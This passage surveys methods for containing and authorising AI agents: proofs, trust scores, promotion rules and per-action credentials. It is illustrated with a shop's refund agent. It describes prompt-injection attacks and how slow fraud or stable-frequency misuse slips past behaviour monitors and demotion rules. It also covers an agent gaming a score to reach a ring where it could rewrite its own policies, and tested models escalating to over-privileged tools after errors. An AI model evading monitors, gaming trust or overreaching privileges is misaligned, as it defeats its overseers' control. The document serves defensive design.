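A proof can cover every possible run, including those that no test has tried. Metere wants to prove capability containment, meaning that every capability appearing in a session is listed in the skill's manifest. He treats the skill's scripts separately from the model's tool calls. The scripts are ordinary programs, so an analyser can work out their possible effects in advance. The model is unpredictable, so he assumes it may request anything and tries to prove that the runtime contains it.

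For the scripts, Metere proposes static analysis by abstract interpretation. The analyser reads a script without running it and replaces exact values with summaries. For example, a web address might become "any address under example.com". Because each summary covers at least everything the script could do, a sound analyser may report effects that never happen, but it doesn't miss any that do. In his example, a skill downloads web pages and summarises them. Its manifest declares network access and reading from a cache folder, but the analysis finds that the script also writes to that folder. The skill's author has to declare the write access or change the script. If a script can generate and run new code, the analyser treats it as able to do anything, and the skill can't reach the FORMAL level.

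Metere restricts tool calls with types, the labels that programming languages use to limit what a function accepts. The dispatcher accepts only calls whose capability is on the manifest's list. A type checker confirms this restriction before the runtime starts, and a separate inspection confirms that the model has no other route to an outside service. If a customer's email leads the refund agent to try to delete a file, the call fails because the returns skill doesn't declare deletion.

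Finally, a program searches for any short session in which something changes without a matching log entry. This is called bounded model checking because it covers sessions only up to a fixed length. At each step, the model may request one of the declared capabilities or something outside the list. If the list has n capabilities and the session has K steps, the number of possible sequences, or traces, is

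(n + 1)ᴷ

The returns skill has three capabilities (reading orders, writing to customers and paying refunds). Each step in a trace is either one of these or an action outside the list, so there are 4² = 16 traces of two steps, such as "read, pay" and "pay, outside the list". Ten capabilities and eight steps give 11⁸, or about 214 million, traces, which a computer can check one by one.

Metere's worked example has a bound of 100 steps because he expects the runtime to compare its log with the world about that often. The example's three capabilities give about 10⁶⁰ traces, far too many to enumerate. Metere instead uses Z3, a solver that reasons about all the traces as a single logical formula, and reports that it finishes in a few seconds. But the software he released contains no such solver and searches exhaustively, so its users have to accept a much shorter bound or add a solver themselves.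 For longer sessions, they depend on the comparison at runtime, which can reveal an unlogged refund only after the money has gone.

The released static analysis also looks only for text patterns, although Metere's theorem requires an analyser that misses nothing. Bhardwaj's tool SkillFortify falls short of that requirement too. Bhardwaj proves its analysis sound, but only for the operations that it extracts from a skill, which don't include commands that a script assembles from fragments while running. On a benchmark of 540 generated skills, SkillFortify raised no false alarms but missed 20 of the 270 malicious skills, including all eight that used dependency confusion. In this attack, a malicious package is given the name of one that the victim already relies on. Recognising it requires a list of known packages, which the skill's own files don't contain. Bhardwaj had expected that tracking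 how data flows from sensitive sources to the network would reveal further attacks, but it found none that the patterns had missed.

Metere's three methods also do not evaluate a skill's written instructions, the part that influences the model most. The static analysis reads only the scripts, so a skill without scripts passes automatically. The typed dispatcher depends on the manifest's list, and the released search depends on that list and the number of steps, so two skills with the same list get the same result from both. A skill that has no scripts and declares email in its manifest could therefore qualify for FORMAL even if its instructions are to send the customer list to a stranger, unless the person who signs the attestation reads them and objects.

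### Denied requests and hidden data

Metere's definition of containment counts every request, including those the gate denies, so no runtime can guarantee containment for a model that is free to request anything. If the refund agent requests a file deletion once, deletion appears in the session's trace, so containment has failed even though the dispatcher refused the call.

He nevertheless concludes in his main theorem that containment holds. He proves that no undeclared request reaches an outside service, then treats this as if no undeclared request had occurred. The error is easy to fix by counting only the requests that the runtime carries out. The corrected theorem still assures the shop that the agent can't act outside the list, which is what the shop most needs from containment. The shop should still log denied requests, because a sudden series of them may be the first sign that someone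 has hijacked the agent.

Metere also calculates how much information a hijacked model could leak. If each call can produce only one of n capability names or a refusal, it carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits. For the returns skill, this is log₂ 4 = 2 bits per call. But to send an email, the dispatcher must also pass on arguments, namely the address and the text, and one message can contain thousands of customers' names. The two-bit limit therefore applies only to what an observer could learn from the agent's choice between reading, writing and paying, not to what the agent can put in the email.

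Including the arguments would raise the bound, because they carry information that Metere's calculation omits, although he suggests that summarising them would tighten it. A manifest can restrict some arguments, such as the amount of a payment or the folder a script reads. Free text is much harder to restrict, because a reply to a customer and a stolen customer list may use the same capability and even go to the same kind of address.

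### Checking the proof again

A proof of the corrected theorem would be of little use if the shop had to take the author's word that it was valid. Metere's solution comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. A program's author supplies a proof with the program, and the recipient checks the proof mechanically before running the program. The recipient doesn't need to trust the author, because an invalid proof fails the check.

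In Metere's version, the skill comes with the results of all three methods and a signed statement that lists their hashes. When the runtime loads the skill, it repeats the static analysis, the type check and the search, and compares the new results with the supplied ones. If someone altered a script after the analysis, the results differ and the skill loses its FORMAL level. The runtime therefore does most of the work again, whereas in Necula's approach it only checks a finished proof. As in Necula's approach, the shop doesn't have to trust the author, as long as the checking tools are correct.

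*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports errors in three proof checkers and five solvers, including Z3, which is good reason to doubt such tools' results. Some of the solvers reported that a problem had no solution when it had one. In Metere's search, such an answer would certify a runtime in which an unlogged action is possible. This kind of error is also hard to notice because the solver has no solution to display for others to check.

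Philipp's remedy is to demand a certificate that lists the steps of the argument. Take four conditions on two statements, x and y:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Conditions 1 and 2 together require x to be true. Condition 3 then requires y to be true and condition 4 requires it to be false, so no solution exists. A certificate lists which conditions to combine at each step. The checker only has to follow these steps, and it can be small enough for researchers to prove it correct. Philipp had AI agents write such checkers and the proofs that they are correct, and certified all 3,726 solver answers used to verify 20 program packages.

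Proofs shorten the chain of trust but don't eliminate it. Philipp publishes a list of what his system still relies on without proof, including the core of a proof assistant, several programs that read input files and a person's review of each specification. He prevents the agents that write the proofs from changing the specifications, because an agent could otherwise weaken a requirement until it became trivial. A protected specification can still be wrong. For example, the refund agent could be proven never to pay more than 100 euros per refund and still pay a fraudster 100 euros for each of 50 invented orders.

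### A score instead of separate checks

Metere's levels are cumulative. A skill reaches TESTED only if a signer has also examined it, so good test results can't make up for the missing examination. Bhardwaj instead adds the evidence together. SkillFortify rates a skill from 0 to 1 on its provenance (P), the result of static analysis (B, for behaviour), its standing in the community (C) and its security history (H). With the default weights, the trust score is

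T = 0.3P + 0.3B + 0.2C + 0.2H

Scores below 0.25 give level L0 ("unsigned"). L1 ("signed") starts at 0.25, L2 ("community verified") at 0.50, and L3 ("formally verified") at 0.75. Bhardwaj took the idea of graded levels from SLSA, but his levels depend on the combined score, whereas SLSA's Build levels concern only how the package was built. If a skill depends on others, SkillFortify multiplies the skill's score by the lowest of their scores.

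Bhardwaj proves that better evidence never lowers the score, which follows directly from adding terms with non-negative weights. But adding also lets good evidence of one kind hide bad evidence of another, as four invented skills without dependencies show:

| Skill | P | B | C | H | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed and popular, with a critical capability violation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | L2, "community verified" |
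| Anonymous, unsigned and popular, with a clean analysis | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | L2, "community verified" |
| Anonymous, unsigned and unused, with a clean analysis | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | L2, "community verified" |
| Signed and popular, with a poor analysis result | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | L3, "formally verified" |

A shop that accepted only L2 and above would install a skill with a known critical violation, as well as a different skill that nobody had ever used. A skill could reach L3 without anything like a proof. The shop could prevent this by setting a minimum for each kind of evidence and using the score only to rank the skills that meet every minimum.

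SkillFortify also lowers a skill's score over time if nobody updates it. At the default rate, the score halves about every 69 days, so even a skill with a perfect score falls out of L3 after 29 days. An update restores the score once SkillFortify has rated the new version. Metere treats updates the opposite way. His evidence applies only to the exact files examined, so a changed script must be verified again. SkillFortify's rule makes sense for the risk that attackers find flaws in neglected software. Metere's rule is safer against a takeover like the one at Red Hat, where the harm arrived in an update.

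## Letting an agent earn privileges while it runs

Checks done before an agent starts work cover conditions that somebody thought to test. Real customers return gifts without an order number or ask for half a refund in vouchers, and the shop learns how the agent handles these requests only when they arrive. The case for earned trust starts from the fact that a record of real work covers the conditions that matter, including those no tester imagined.

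Some standards are also hard to write into a test. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, point out that experts cannot fully explain much of what they know. An experienced shop assistant may spot a suspicious refund request without being able to state the rule she applied. Her corrections to the agent's drafts reflect that rule, even though nobody can write it into a test.

Weber and Taneja, of the company Pheo, also ran a small trial of what happens when requests change. One language model wrote answers and another graded them from 0 to 1 on six qualities. With the method of generating answers chosen during set-up, the mean grade was 0.957. When the requests moved to a new topic, it fell to 0.930, and the grade for giving a clear and realistic next step was only 0.770. Switching to another method brought the mean back to 0.957. The trial used 40 to 60 prompts per condition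 and reported no confidence intervals, so it illustrates that quality measured in advance can fall but doesn't show how often or how far.

Companies already extend trust to employees this way. They hire someone based on an interview and references, check the first weeks of work closely, and raise the person's spending limit later. It would be odd to ignore a year of good work because it came after the interview. The comparison is weaker for an agent that a single email can redirect, and how much an incident-free period proves is a separate question. But an operator who never uses an agent's record must either approve every action indefinitely or rely on checks made before deployment.

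Metere's frozen sessions leave some room for this argument, because an operator may still set a higher level before the next session. A shop could study three months of refunds and promote its agent at the nightly restart. Frozen sessions conflict more directly with systems that raise privileges while the agent is working, especially when a formula makes the decision.

### Promotion by people

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, a computer security industry body, gives agents job titles. An Intern may only read data and report. A Junior recommends actions and carries them out once a person approves them. A Senior acts alone within set limits and notifies people afterwards. A Principal runs a whole domain and passes only unusual cases to a person.

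To move up a level, an agent must pass five gates:

| Gate | Intern to Junior | Junior to Senior | Senior to Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 weeks at the old level, availability over 99% | 4 weeks, accuracy over 95%, availability over 99.5% | 8 weeks, accuracy over 99%, availability over 99.9% |
| Security validation | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | The same, plus penetration testing | The same, plus adversarial testing |
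| Business value | Measures of success, a baseline and stakeholder sign-off | The same, plus a calculation of return on investment | As for Senior |
| Incident record | No critical incidents | The same, with causes analysed and fixes verified | As for Senior |
| Governance sign-off | Technical and business owners | The same, plus the security team | The same, plus the risk committee |

The security gate uses methods from approaches that verify agents in advance, so the framework adds a working record to such checks rather than replacing them. People also make the final decision at every step, so even an agent with a perfect record stays at its current level until the named owners sign.

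The fastest route from Intern to Principal takes 14 weeks. The Cloud Security Alliance lists automatic refunds within limits as work for a Senior, a level the shop's refund agent could reach after six weeks. For the first two weeks, the agent would only read orders and write reports. For the next four, a person would approve all of its roughly 240 emails and refunds a day. Building this record would take about 6,720 approvals, or 56 hours at 30 seconds each, and this is the same labour that the promotion should later save.

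At Junior level, accuracy means the share of recommendations that people accept. An agent could have 11 of its 240 daily recommendations rejected and still pass the 95 percent threshold. Those 11 mistakes do no harm because a person checks each recommendation first. At the same error rate, a Senior agent would send out 11 wrong emails or refunds a day before anyone looked at them. The percentage also counts a clumsy greeting and a refund to a fraudster as one error each. The ban on critical incidents is meant to catch the serious cases, but the Cloud Security Alliance doesn't define "critical".

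Accuracy becomes harder to measure after the promotion. Nobody accepts or rejects a Senior's actions in advance, so someone has to review them afterwards to check whether more than 99 percent were right. The framework includes no method for this review. A shop might have a second employee recheck a random sample of refunds each week, which would take far less work than approving all of them.

The only case the Cloud Security Alliance describes is an unaudited anecdote. An unnamed healthcare IT team had a near miss with an automated workflow that held too many privileges. It then introduced an agent as an Intern, promoted it to Junior after two weeks, and found that people approved more than 95 percent of its recommendations unchanged. The account ends with the agent still a Junior, when a person had to approve everything it did. Even if accurate, the case doesn't test whether an agent that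 behaves well under supervision will behave well without it. The Cloud Security Alliance also directs readers who want help or certification to a company, MassiveScale.AI, whose name appears in the address of the framework's code repository.

### A promotion rule for each skill

Under Weber and Taneja's scheme, a person promotes an agent one skill at a time. A refund agent that writes good emails could send them alone while a person still approves its payments. For each skill, the agent starts by only observing people at work. A person may then let it write drafts in isolation (L0), later propose outputs that take effect after approval (L1), and finally act alone under monitoring (L2).

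The first step, from observing to L0, needs only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Later steps depend on how often people correct the agent. Weber and Taneja divide its outputs into consecutive windows of equal size. For a window W, the correction rate is

ρ(W) = corrected outputs in W / all outputs in W

The agent moves up from one level to the next under this rule:

promote ⇔ C1 ∧ C2 ∧ (no scorer ∨ Q1) ∧ H = 1

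- C1 requires improvement: the correction rate in the current window must be lower than three windows earlier.
- C2 requires a correction rate at or below a fixed limit.
- Q1 applies only if the operator has a validated program for scoring quality. A minimum share of the outputs in the window must then reach an acceptable score.
- H equals 1 only if a person has recorded an authorisation.

Suppose the shop uses windows of 200 draft refunds and a limit of 4 percent, and people correct 24, 18, 9 and 6 drafts in the first four windows. The correction rates are 12, 9, 4.5 and 3 percent. The fourth rate is below both the limit and the 12 percent of three windows earlier, so the agent becomes eligible, but it still needs the owner's authorisation.

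C1 can promote an agent that began badly and improved while holding back one that was good from the start. An agent that needed no corrections in any of the four windows would fail, because its correction rate could not fall below zero. An agent with a steady rate of 1 percent would also fail. Weber and Taneja use C1 to detect real learning, since their agent draws on past corrections when it writes new answers. But the shop mainly needs to know how well the agent works now, which C2 measures. The shop could drop C1, or waive it for agents whose rates are already very low.

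A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention, a danger that Weber and Taneja recognise.

Demotion is easier than promotion. A skill loses its level automatically if the correction rate rises above a second limit or the requests look too different from those the agent has seen before. To regain the level, the agent has to satisfy the whole rule again and get a new authorisation. This makes sense for a shop, because demoting a good agent for a day takes up some staff time, while leaving a bad one in charge of payments can lose money the shop never recovers.

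At L2, however, there is much less evidence to trigger automatic demotion, because people intervene only in exceptional cases and so make few corrections whether or not the agent is doing well. If the agent pays 30 fraudulent refunds and nobody notices, the correction rate stays at zero. The check for unfamiliar requests may not help either, because a careful fraudster's email looks like any other. The shop would have to keep reviewing a sample of refunds for the correction rate to show how well the agent is doing at this level.

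Weber and Taneja measured the quality of answers in their trial but didn't test whether the promotion rule picks the right agents. They also give no values for the limits.

### Promotion by score

In April 2026, Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of open-source packages for controlling agents. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* argues that dividing agents into trusted and untrusted doesn't suit systems that change constantly. The toolkit instead gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1000, which rises and falls with its behaviour. Metere rejected this kind of continuous score in favour of four named levels.

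Microsoft's draft specification *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026) gives every new agent a starting score of 500, regardless of what is known about it, unless the agent that created it has a lower ceiling. The score is a weighted combination of five measures: policy compliance and security (25 percent each), output quality (20 percent), and efficient use of resources and cooperation with other agents (15 percent each). As with Bhardwaj's score for skills, good results on one measure can offset bad results on another. An agent with full marks on four measures and zero for security would score 750, which falls in the tier Microsoft calls "trusted".

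Under the specification, single events also change the score. A positive signal adds 5 points by default. The package description of AgentMesh, the toolkit's component for identity and scoring, shows a score rising from 820 to 838 after one compliant data export. At 5 points each, an agent needs 80 positive signals to climb from 500 to 900. If each email and refund counted as a positive signal and nothing lowered the score, the shop's agent would reach 900 in a third of a day. The Cloud Security Alliance requires 14 weeks before an agent reaches its top level, whereas Microsoft's score has no minimum period. An event with a severity weight of 1 lowers the score by 100 points, which 20 positive signals would restore.

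An idle agent's score also falls, by default 2 points for every hour since its last positive signal, down to a floor of 100. This is meant to make agents keep showing that they deserve trust. But a new agent that sat idle from the start would drop from 500 to 300 in 100 hours, and just after that the default settings would revoke its credentials, although it had done nothing wrong. An agent that works only at the end of each month would need a slower decay.

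Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025) sensibly requires the runtime, when one agent deals with another, to use the score in a central registry and treat the score an agent reports about itself as informational only. Less reassuringly, the identity specification requires the runtime to assume a score of 500 when it cannot look up an agent's score. That is also the default threshold for generally permitting actions, so an agent whose misconduct had reduced its score to 350 would gain trust whenever the lookup failed. The specification nevertheless lists failed lookups among the errors that the runtime handles by refusing access.

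The toolkit also looks for sudden changes in behaviour. It compares how often an agent performed each kind of action in the last hour (P) with the frequencies over the previous 30 days (Q), using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a))

The sum runs over all kinds of action a, and by default a value above 0.5 triggers an alert. If we count only emails and refunds, the shop's agent normally sends five emails for every refund. If an attacker raised refunds to half of all its actions, the value would be about 0.29 with natural logarithms or 0.42 with base 2, both too low to trigger an alert. An attacker who redirected the usual number of refunds to other accounts would not change the frequencies. The method can detect an agent that suddenly starts deleting files, but it detects fraud poorly when the fraud is part of the agent's normal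 work.

### Whether an agent can earn the right to change the rules

The score determines which of four privilege rings the agent occupies. Ring 0 is the most powerful, as in a computer processor. Microsoft's own documents disagree about who may enter it. In *Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), mosiddi, who posts for Microsoft under that user name, gave one set of thresholds on 9 April. The draft specification of 17 May, Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), gives another and uses a scale from 0 to 1:

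| Ring | Post of 9 April | Specification of 17 May |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Score of 900 or more; full access, "can modify policies" | Never assigned by score; a human engineer must attest each operation |
| 1 | 700 or more; wider access to tools | Above 0.95, plus a separate condition called consensus; irreversible actions |
| 2 | 400 or more; standard tools | Above 0.60; reversible actions |
| 3 | Below 400; read-only | Everything else; read-only |

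Under the April thresholds, an ordinary agent could reach Ring 0 by behaving well, and could then rewrite the policies that control it. An agent that had behaved well only to get there could remove the rule that would demote it. Under the May specification, the standard interface always refuses Ring 0 access, and a human engineer has to approve Ring 0 operations through a separate channel. Microsoft's *Execution Sandboxing*, an undated tutorial, also states that a score alone never gets an agent into Ring 0.

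The answer in the May specification is no, but some installations may not follow it, so an operator should check what the installed version does. The April post describes the thresholds as fully configurable, and a tutorial on Zenn, a Japanese site for programmers, still pairs scores of 900 and above with Ring 0 and full access.

The documents are also inconsistent about where agents start. The April post puts new agents in Ring 3, but under its own thresholds the starting score of 500 would place them in Ring 2. Under the May thresholds, 500 out of 1000 is 0.50, which does put them in Ring 3.

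Under the May specification, the refund agent needs Ring 1 to send any email or pay any refund, because these actions are irreversible. To reach Ring 1, it must score above 0.95, and it can raise its score only by reading orders and doing work that the runtime can undo. The shop would then let it pay refunds because it had done other tasks well. Supervised refunds, as in the Cloud Security Alliance's Junior level, would be more relevant evidence.

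An agent can also gain privileges temporarily during a session. If it has a score of at least 0.85 and an attestation from a sponsor, it may enter Ring 1 for five minutes by default and an hour at most. The short limit reduces the damage it can do, though the refund agent could still make many payments in five minutes. It isn't clear whether users of the free public preview can try this. The tutorial says that the preview refuses every such request, but the specification lists the reason given for those refusals as reserved for future use.

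The toolkit's means of withdrawing trust are also unfinished. The specification describes a quarantine for misbehaving agents, but according to the same document, the reference implementation doesn't yet enforce it. Microsoft reports more than 9,500 tests of the toolkit's code, but these don't show that agents with high scores later behave better than agents with low ones.

### Losing trust quickly and slowly

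A system that scores agents also needs a rule for how quickly an agent's level should follow its score. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) study a rule called TRAP (Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy), which raises an agent's level slowly and lowers it immediately after a sharp fall in its score. They openly report where the rule fails.

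At regular intervals, TRAP receives estimates of the agent's trustworthiness (T), the stability of its behaviour (S) and the risk of its situation (R), each between 0 and 1. It combines them into a readiness score:

g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

Five thresholds, at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, divide the scores into levels 0 to 5. A score of 0.535 is above three of them, so it maps to level 3. The agent's first score determines its first level. TRAP therefore doesn't solve the bootstrap problem, because somebody has to estimate T before the agent has a record.

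At each later interval, the rule works as follows:

1. It calculates the new score and subtracts the previous one.
2. If the score has dropped by more than 0.10, it lowers the agent to the level that matches the new score and resets a counter to zero. If the agent's level is already lower than that, it stays where it is.
3. Otherwise, if the score is at least 0.05 above the threshold for the next level, it adds one to the counter. When the counter reaches three, the agent rises by one level and the counter returns to zero.
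4. In all other cases, the agent keeps its level and the counter returns to zero.

An agent that starts below level 5, the top level, cannot reach it. Promotion to level 5 requires a score of 0.85, but an agent with perfect trust and stability and no risk scores only 0.80.

Only step 2 can lower the level, and it responds to the size of a single drop. In the following invented example, the refund agent's stability stays at 0.75 while its trustworthiness falls and its risk rises. The last column applies the symmetric rule, which Shihab and colleagues use for comparison. This rule lowers the agent by one level after three consecutive scores more than 0.05 below the band for its current level.

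| Interval | T | R | Readiness | Matching level | Level under TRAP | Level under the symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.535 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.445 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.355 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.265 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.175 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Readiness falls by 0.09 at each of four intervals. No single drop exceeds 0.10, so TRAP keeps the agent at level 3 even when its readiness supports only level 0. If readiness had fallen by the full 0.36 in one interval, TRAP would have lowered the agent to level 0 immediately. Two agents with the same readiness can therefore have different levels, depending on how quickly their readiness fell.

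Shihab and colleagues measured this effect with 100 simulated traces, each a series of 100 intervals. Conditions are stable at first, deteriorate at interval 40 and begin to recover at interval 60. In the original version, the deterioration arrives all at once. In three later versions, the researchers spread it over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. They counted how many of the 20 intervals from 40 to 59 the agent spent at a higher level than its readiness supported:

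| Deterioration spread over | TRAP | Symmetric rule | A level that never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
| 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

When conditions collapse suddenly, TRAP restricts the agent immediately in all 100 traces, while the symmetric rule takes two more intervals to make its first reduction. When conditions worsen gradually, TRAP leaves the agent with excess authority for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. TRAP lowers the agent's level in only 4 of the 100 traces when the decline takes 5 intervals, and in none when it takes longer. When the decline takes 10 or 20 intervals, TRAP does slightly worse than never changing the level, because in five traces it had promoted the agent before the decline began.

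TRAP also gives the agent its first promotion sooner after conditions improve, after an average of 10.7 intervals compared with 17.1 under the other rule. The agent doesn't necessarily regain more authority, because TRAP may have demoted it further, and a promotion from a lower level requires less readiness. On the 99 traces in which both rules promoted the agent again, TRAP did so earlier on 34 and at the same time on 65. On average, 55.5 percent of TRAP's promotions during recovery came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48 percent under the other rule.

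All these traces are synthetic. The researchers drew T, S and R from random distributions, without running an agent or attaching real permissions to the levels, and they judged excess authority by the readiness score's own bands. The shop therefore can't use the averages to estimate how often its agent will decline slowly or how much money it would lose. The blind spot comes from step 2, not from the simulation. Any agent whose readiness falls by no more than 0.10 at a time will keep its level, however low the score gets.

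A slow decline is also a realistic danger for the shop. Fraudsters may learn over several weeks which stories the agent believes, and each week's refunds may look only a little worse than the last. Shihab and colleagues suggest keeping the immediate response to a sharp drop and adding a second rule that demotes the agent when its readiness has fallen below its level. They haven't tested this combination. The shop would have to decide how long to wait before applying the second rule, since a short delay could demote a good agent after a few noisy readings and a long one would let a declining agent keep paying refunds.

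## Authorising each action under a limit set in advance

A trust level stays in force until someone or something changes it, and most of that time the agent has rights it isn't using. Even when no customer has written, the refund agent is still allowed to read every order and pay out up to 100 euros at a time. A third group of researchers would give an agent only a small baseline of standing authority, such as permission to read its inbox, and grant anything more for one action at a time.

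*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's finding that accounts on cloud platforms used only 1 percent of their permissions. Its main example is a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

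The alternative is just-in-time provisioning. When the refund agent proposes to pay Anna 40 euros for a lost parcel, the runtime sends the request to a separate program, the issuer. The issuer checks the request against the shop's policy and creates a credential valid for one payment of 40 euros to Anna within the next two minutes. The payment service accepts the credential only once. Someone who hijacks the agent an hour later has no valid credential to misuse and must get a new request past the issuer to make a payment.

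Surapani and colleagues want the decision made at the tool call because the runtime can then check both whether the authority for the action traces back to a person who delegated it and whether the text that prompted the action came from a source entitled to cause it. A refund may be well within what the shop delegated and still fail the second check, for example because the prompt for it was an instruction hidden in an attachment.

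### An identity that permits nothing

An issuer must identify the program requesting authority, which brings back the credential paradox. Surapani and colleagues address this by giving the program a first identity that carries no right to act. The program uses that identity to request authority for each action.

SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, shows how a program can get that first identity without already having a secret. Its reference implementation, SPIRE, works as follows:

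1. An administrator registers the refund agent with a central server. The entry contains a name and the features by which to recognise the program, such as the user account it runs under or the container image it was started from.
2. A helper program on each machine proves to the server which machine it is on. In a cloud data centre, it can present a document about the machine that the cloud provider has signed.
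3. The refund agent's runtime contacts the helper through a local connection and presents no password or key.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection, and compares that process's features with the registered entries.
5. If they match, the helper gives the runtime a short-lived signed certificate with the registered name, and replaces it before it expires.

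The paradox disappears because the platform observes the program from outside, so the program doesn't have to prove anything itself. The shop still accepts the cloud provider's signature, the operating system's answer and the administrator's entry without proof. SPIFFE also checks only the identity of the process, not what the model has read. A refund agent influenced by a fraudster gets the same certificate as any other refund agent, so the certificate shouldn't permit any payments.

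### Authority at a price

The issuer needs a rule for deciding how much to lend. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent can acquire more authority but pays for it from a budget. The owner sets a free baseline and an envelope, which is the most the agent may hold without a change of policy. Anything between the two is on loan, and the issuer charges for it by the minute:

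cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each loan has a weight w, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Rights with higher weights have shorter maximum terms, for example 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with every recent request, including refused ones, so requests made in a burst soon count much more against the limit.

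The factor s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. The most important combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that can send information out or change something. A session with one of these has s = 1.5, and a session with two has s = 3. The issuer always refuses to grant the third. A session keeps these properties even after it returns the right that introduced them, because what the model has read stays in the transcript.

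The agent sees each price before it chooses a tool, and it can return a right early to stop being charged for it. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all rights above the baseline.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a short simulation, using parameters they chose to make its behaviour visible. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 per minute. A coding agent repairing a failing build borrows read access for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute. It then adds write access for six more minutes, at a combined 14 units a minute, and returns both after using 93 units in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

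In a second task, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to one private repository a minute, and the total charge climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute. The remaining budget can't cover the ninth repository, so the issuer refers that request to the owner and adds later ones to it. The owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories from an agent meant to be summarising issues. The budget runs out soon afterwards, by which time the agent has held eight repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each. The agent's attempt to publish failed because it would have completed the forbidden combination, not because of the budget.

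The researchers prove that the budget limits how much authority an agent can hold over time, whatever the model does. They acknowledge that this limits exposure but not harm, since a leak can take seconds. They therefore recommend ruling out actions that nobody can undo, or requiring approval for each use. That advice covers nearly everything the refund agent does. A minute of write access uses little of the budget but is long enough to pay several fraudulent refunds.

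The forbidden combination is an even bigger obstacle for the shop. Customers' emails are untrusted input, order records are sensitive, and refunds go to the outside world, so the agent's ordinary work needs all three. Parkinson and colleagues describe the same problem for a programmer who moves private code to a public repository. They suggest either an exception that the owner approves for each use or a trusted step that passes cleaned input to a separate session. The shop could have one session read the email and fill in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list. A second session, which never sees the email, would then look up the order and pay the refund. This takes more work to build, but a form with two fixed fields leaves little room for a hidden instruction.

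In 2004, the JASON advisory group proposed charging American intelligence staff for access with risk tokens. One token was worth a day's access to one document by an average employee with a Secret clearance. Later designers expected people to spend carefully for fear of an audit. Agents have no such fear, so Parkinson and colleagues have the issuer enforce the budget. Their central hypothesis, which they haven't tested, is that agents would also choose cheaper rights when they see the prices.

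### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do without prices, using 11 models and 544 simulated tasks. Each task offered six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones, and any of the six could complete the task alone. Two language models and then human experts checked the tasks and removed cases in which a weaker tool would not have been enough. GPT-5.2, one of the two checking models, was also among the 11 tested. To see how agents respond to setbacks, the researchers made calls to the weaker tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to privileges, such as a lost connection. The agent then had up to five turns. A case counted as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool while it still had a weaker one to try.

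Six of the 11 models chose a stronger tool than they needed in more than 30 percent of cases. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B and 55.9 percent for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small models, and below 10 percent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. About nine in ten of GPT-5.2's lapses followed an error. It chose a stronger tool at once in 5 cases, after one weaker tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35.

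Training a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests lowered its score for harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. An instruction to prefer minimal privileges helped, though less once tools began to fail. Training aimed specifically at over-privileged choices worked better, reducing them from 64.9 to 27.0 percent in Qwen3-8B.

These rates don't measure how often agents overreach in real tasks, because the tools were simulated and real toolsets rarely offer three equally good weaker options. A person might also use the administrator account after two connection errors. But the issuer still has reason to withhold the stronger right, since a model with a good record can escalate when something breaks. The findings also count against relying on visible prices alone. The instruction to prefer weaker tools was a kind of price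 signal, and it had less effect in the situation where agents most often escalated.

### Checking the approval when the action takes effect

Even authority issued for a single action can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose a supervisor approves Anna's refund at noon, the agent prepares the payment, and the supervisor withdraws approval a minute later because the parcel has turned up. If the payment service checks only that the order number and amount are correct, the refund still goes through.

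Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, a single-author preprint, proposes to check the approval at the moment of effect, which he calls commit-time authorization. The service that carries out the action needs a complete justification with up to five parts:

- a live approval from someone entitled to give it
- current premises, the facts on which the approval depended, such as the parcel being lost
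- completed prerequisites, such as a second signature
- an exact match between the approved action and the one about to happen
- a path that is still open, so that the action doesn't come from a cancelled branch of the work.

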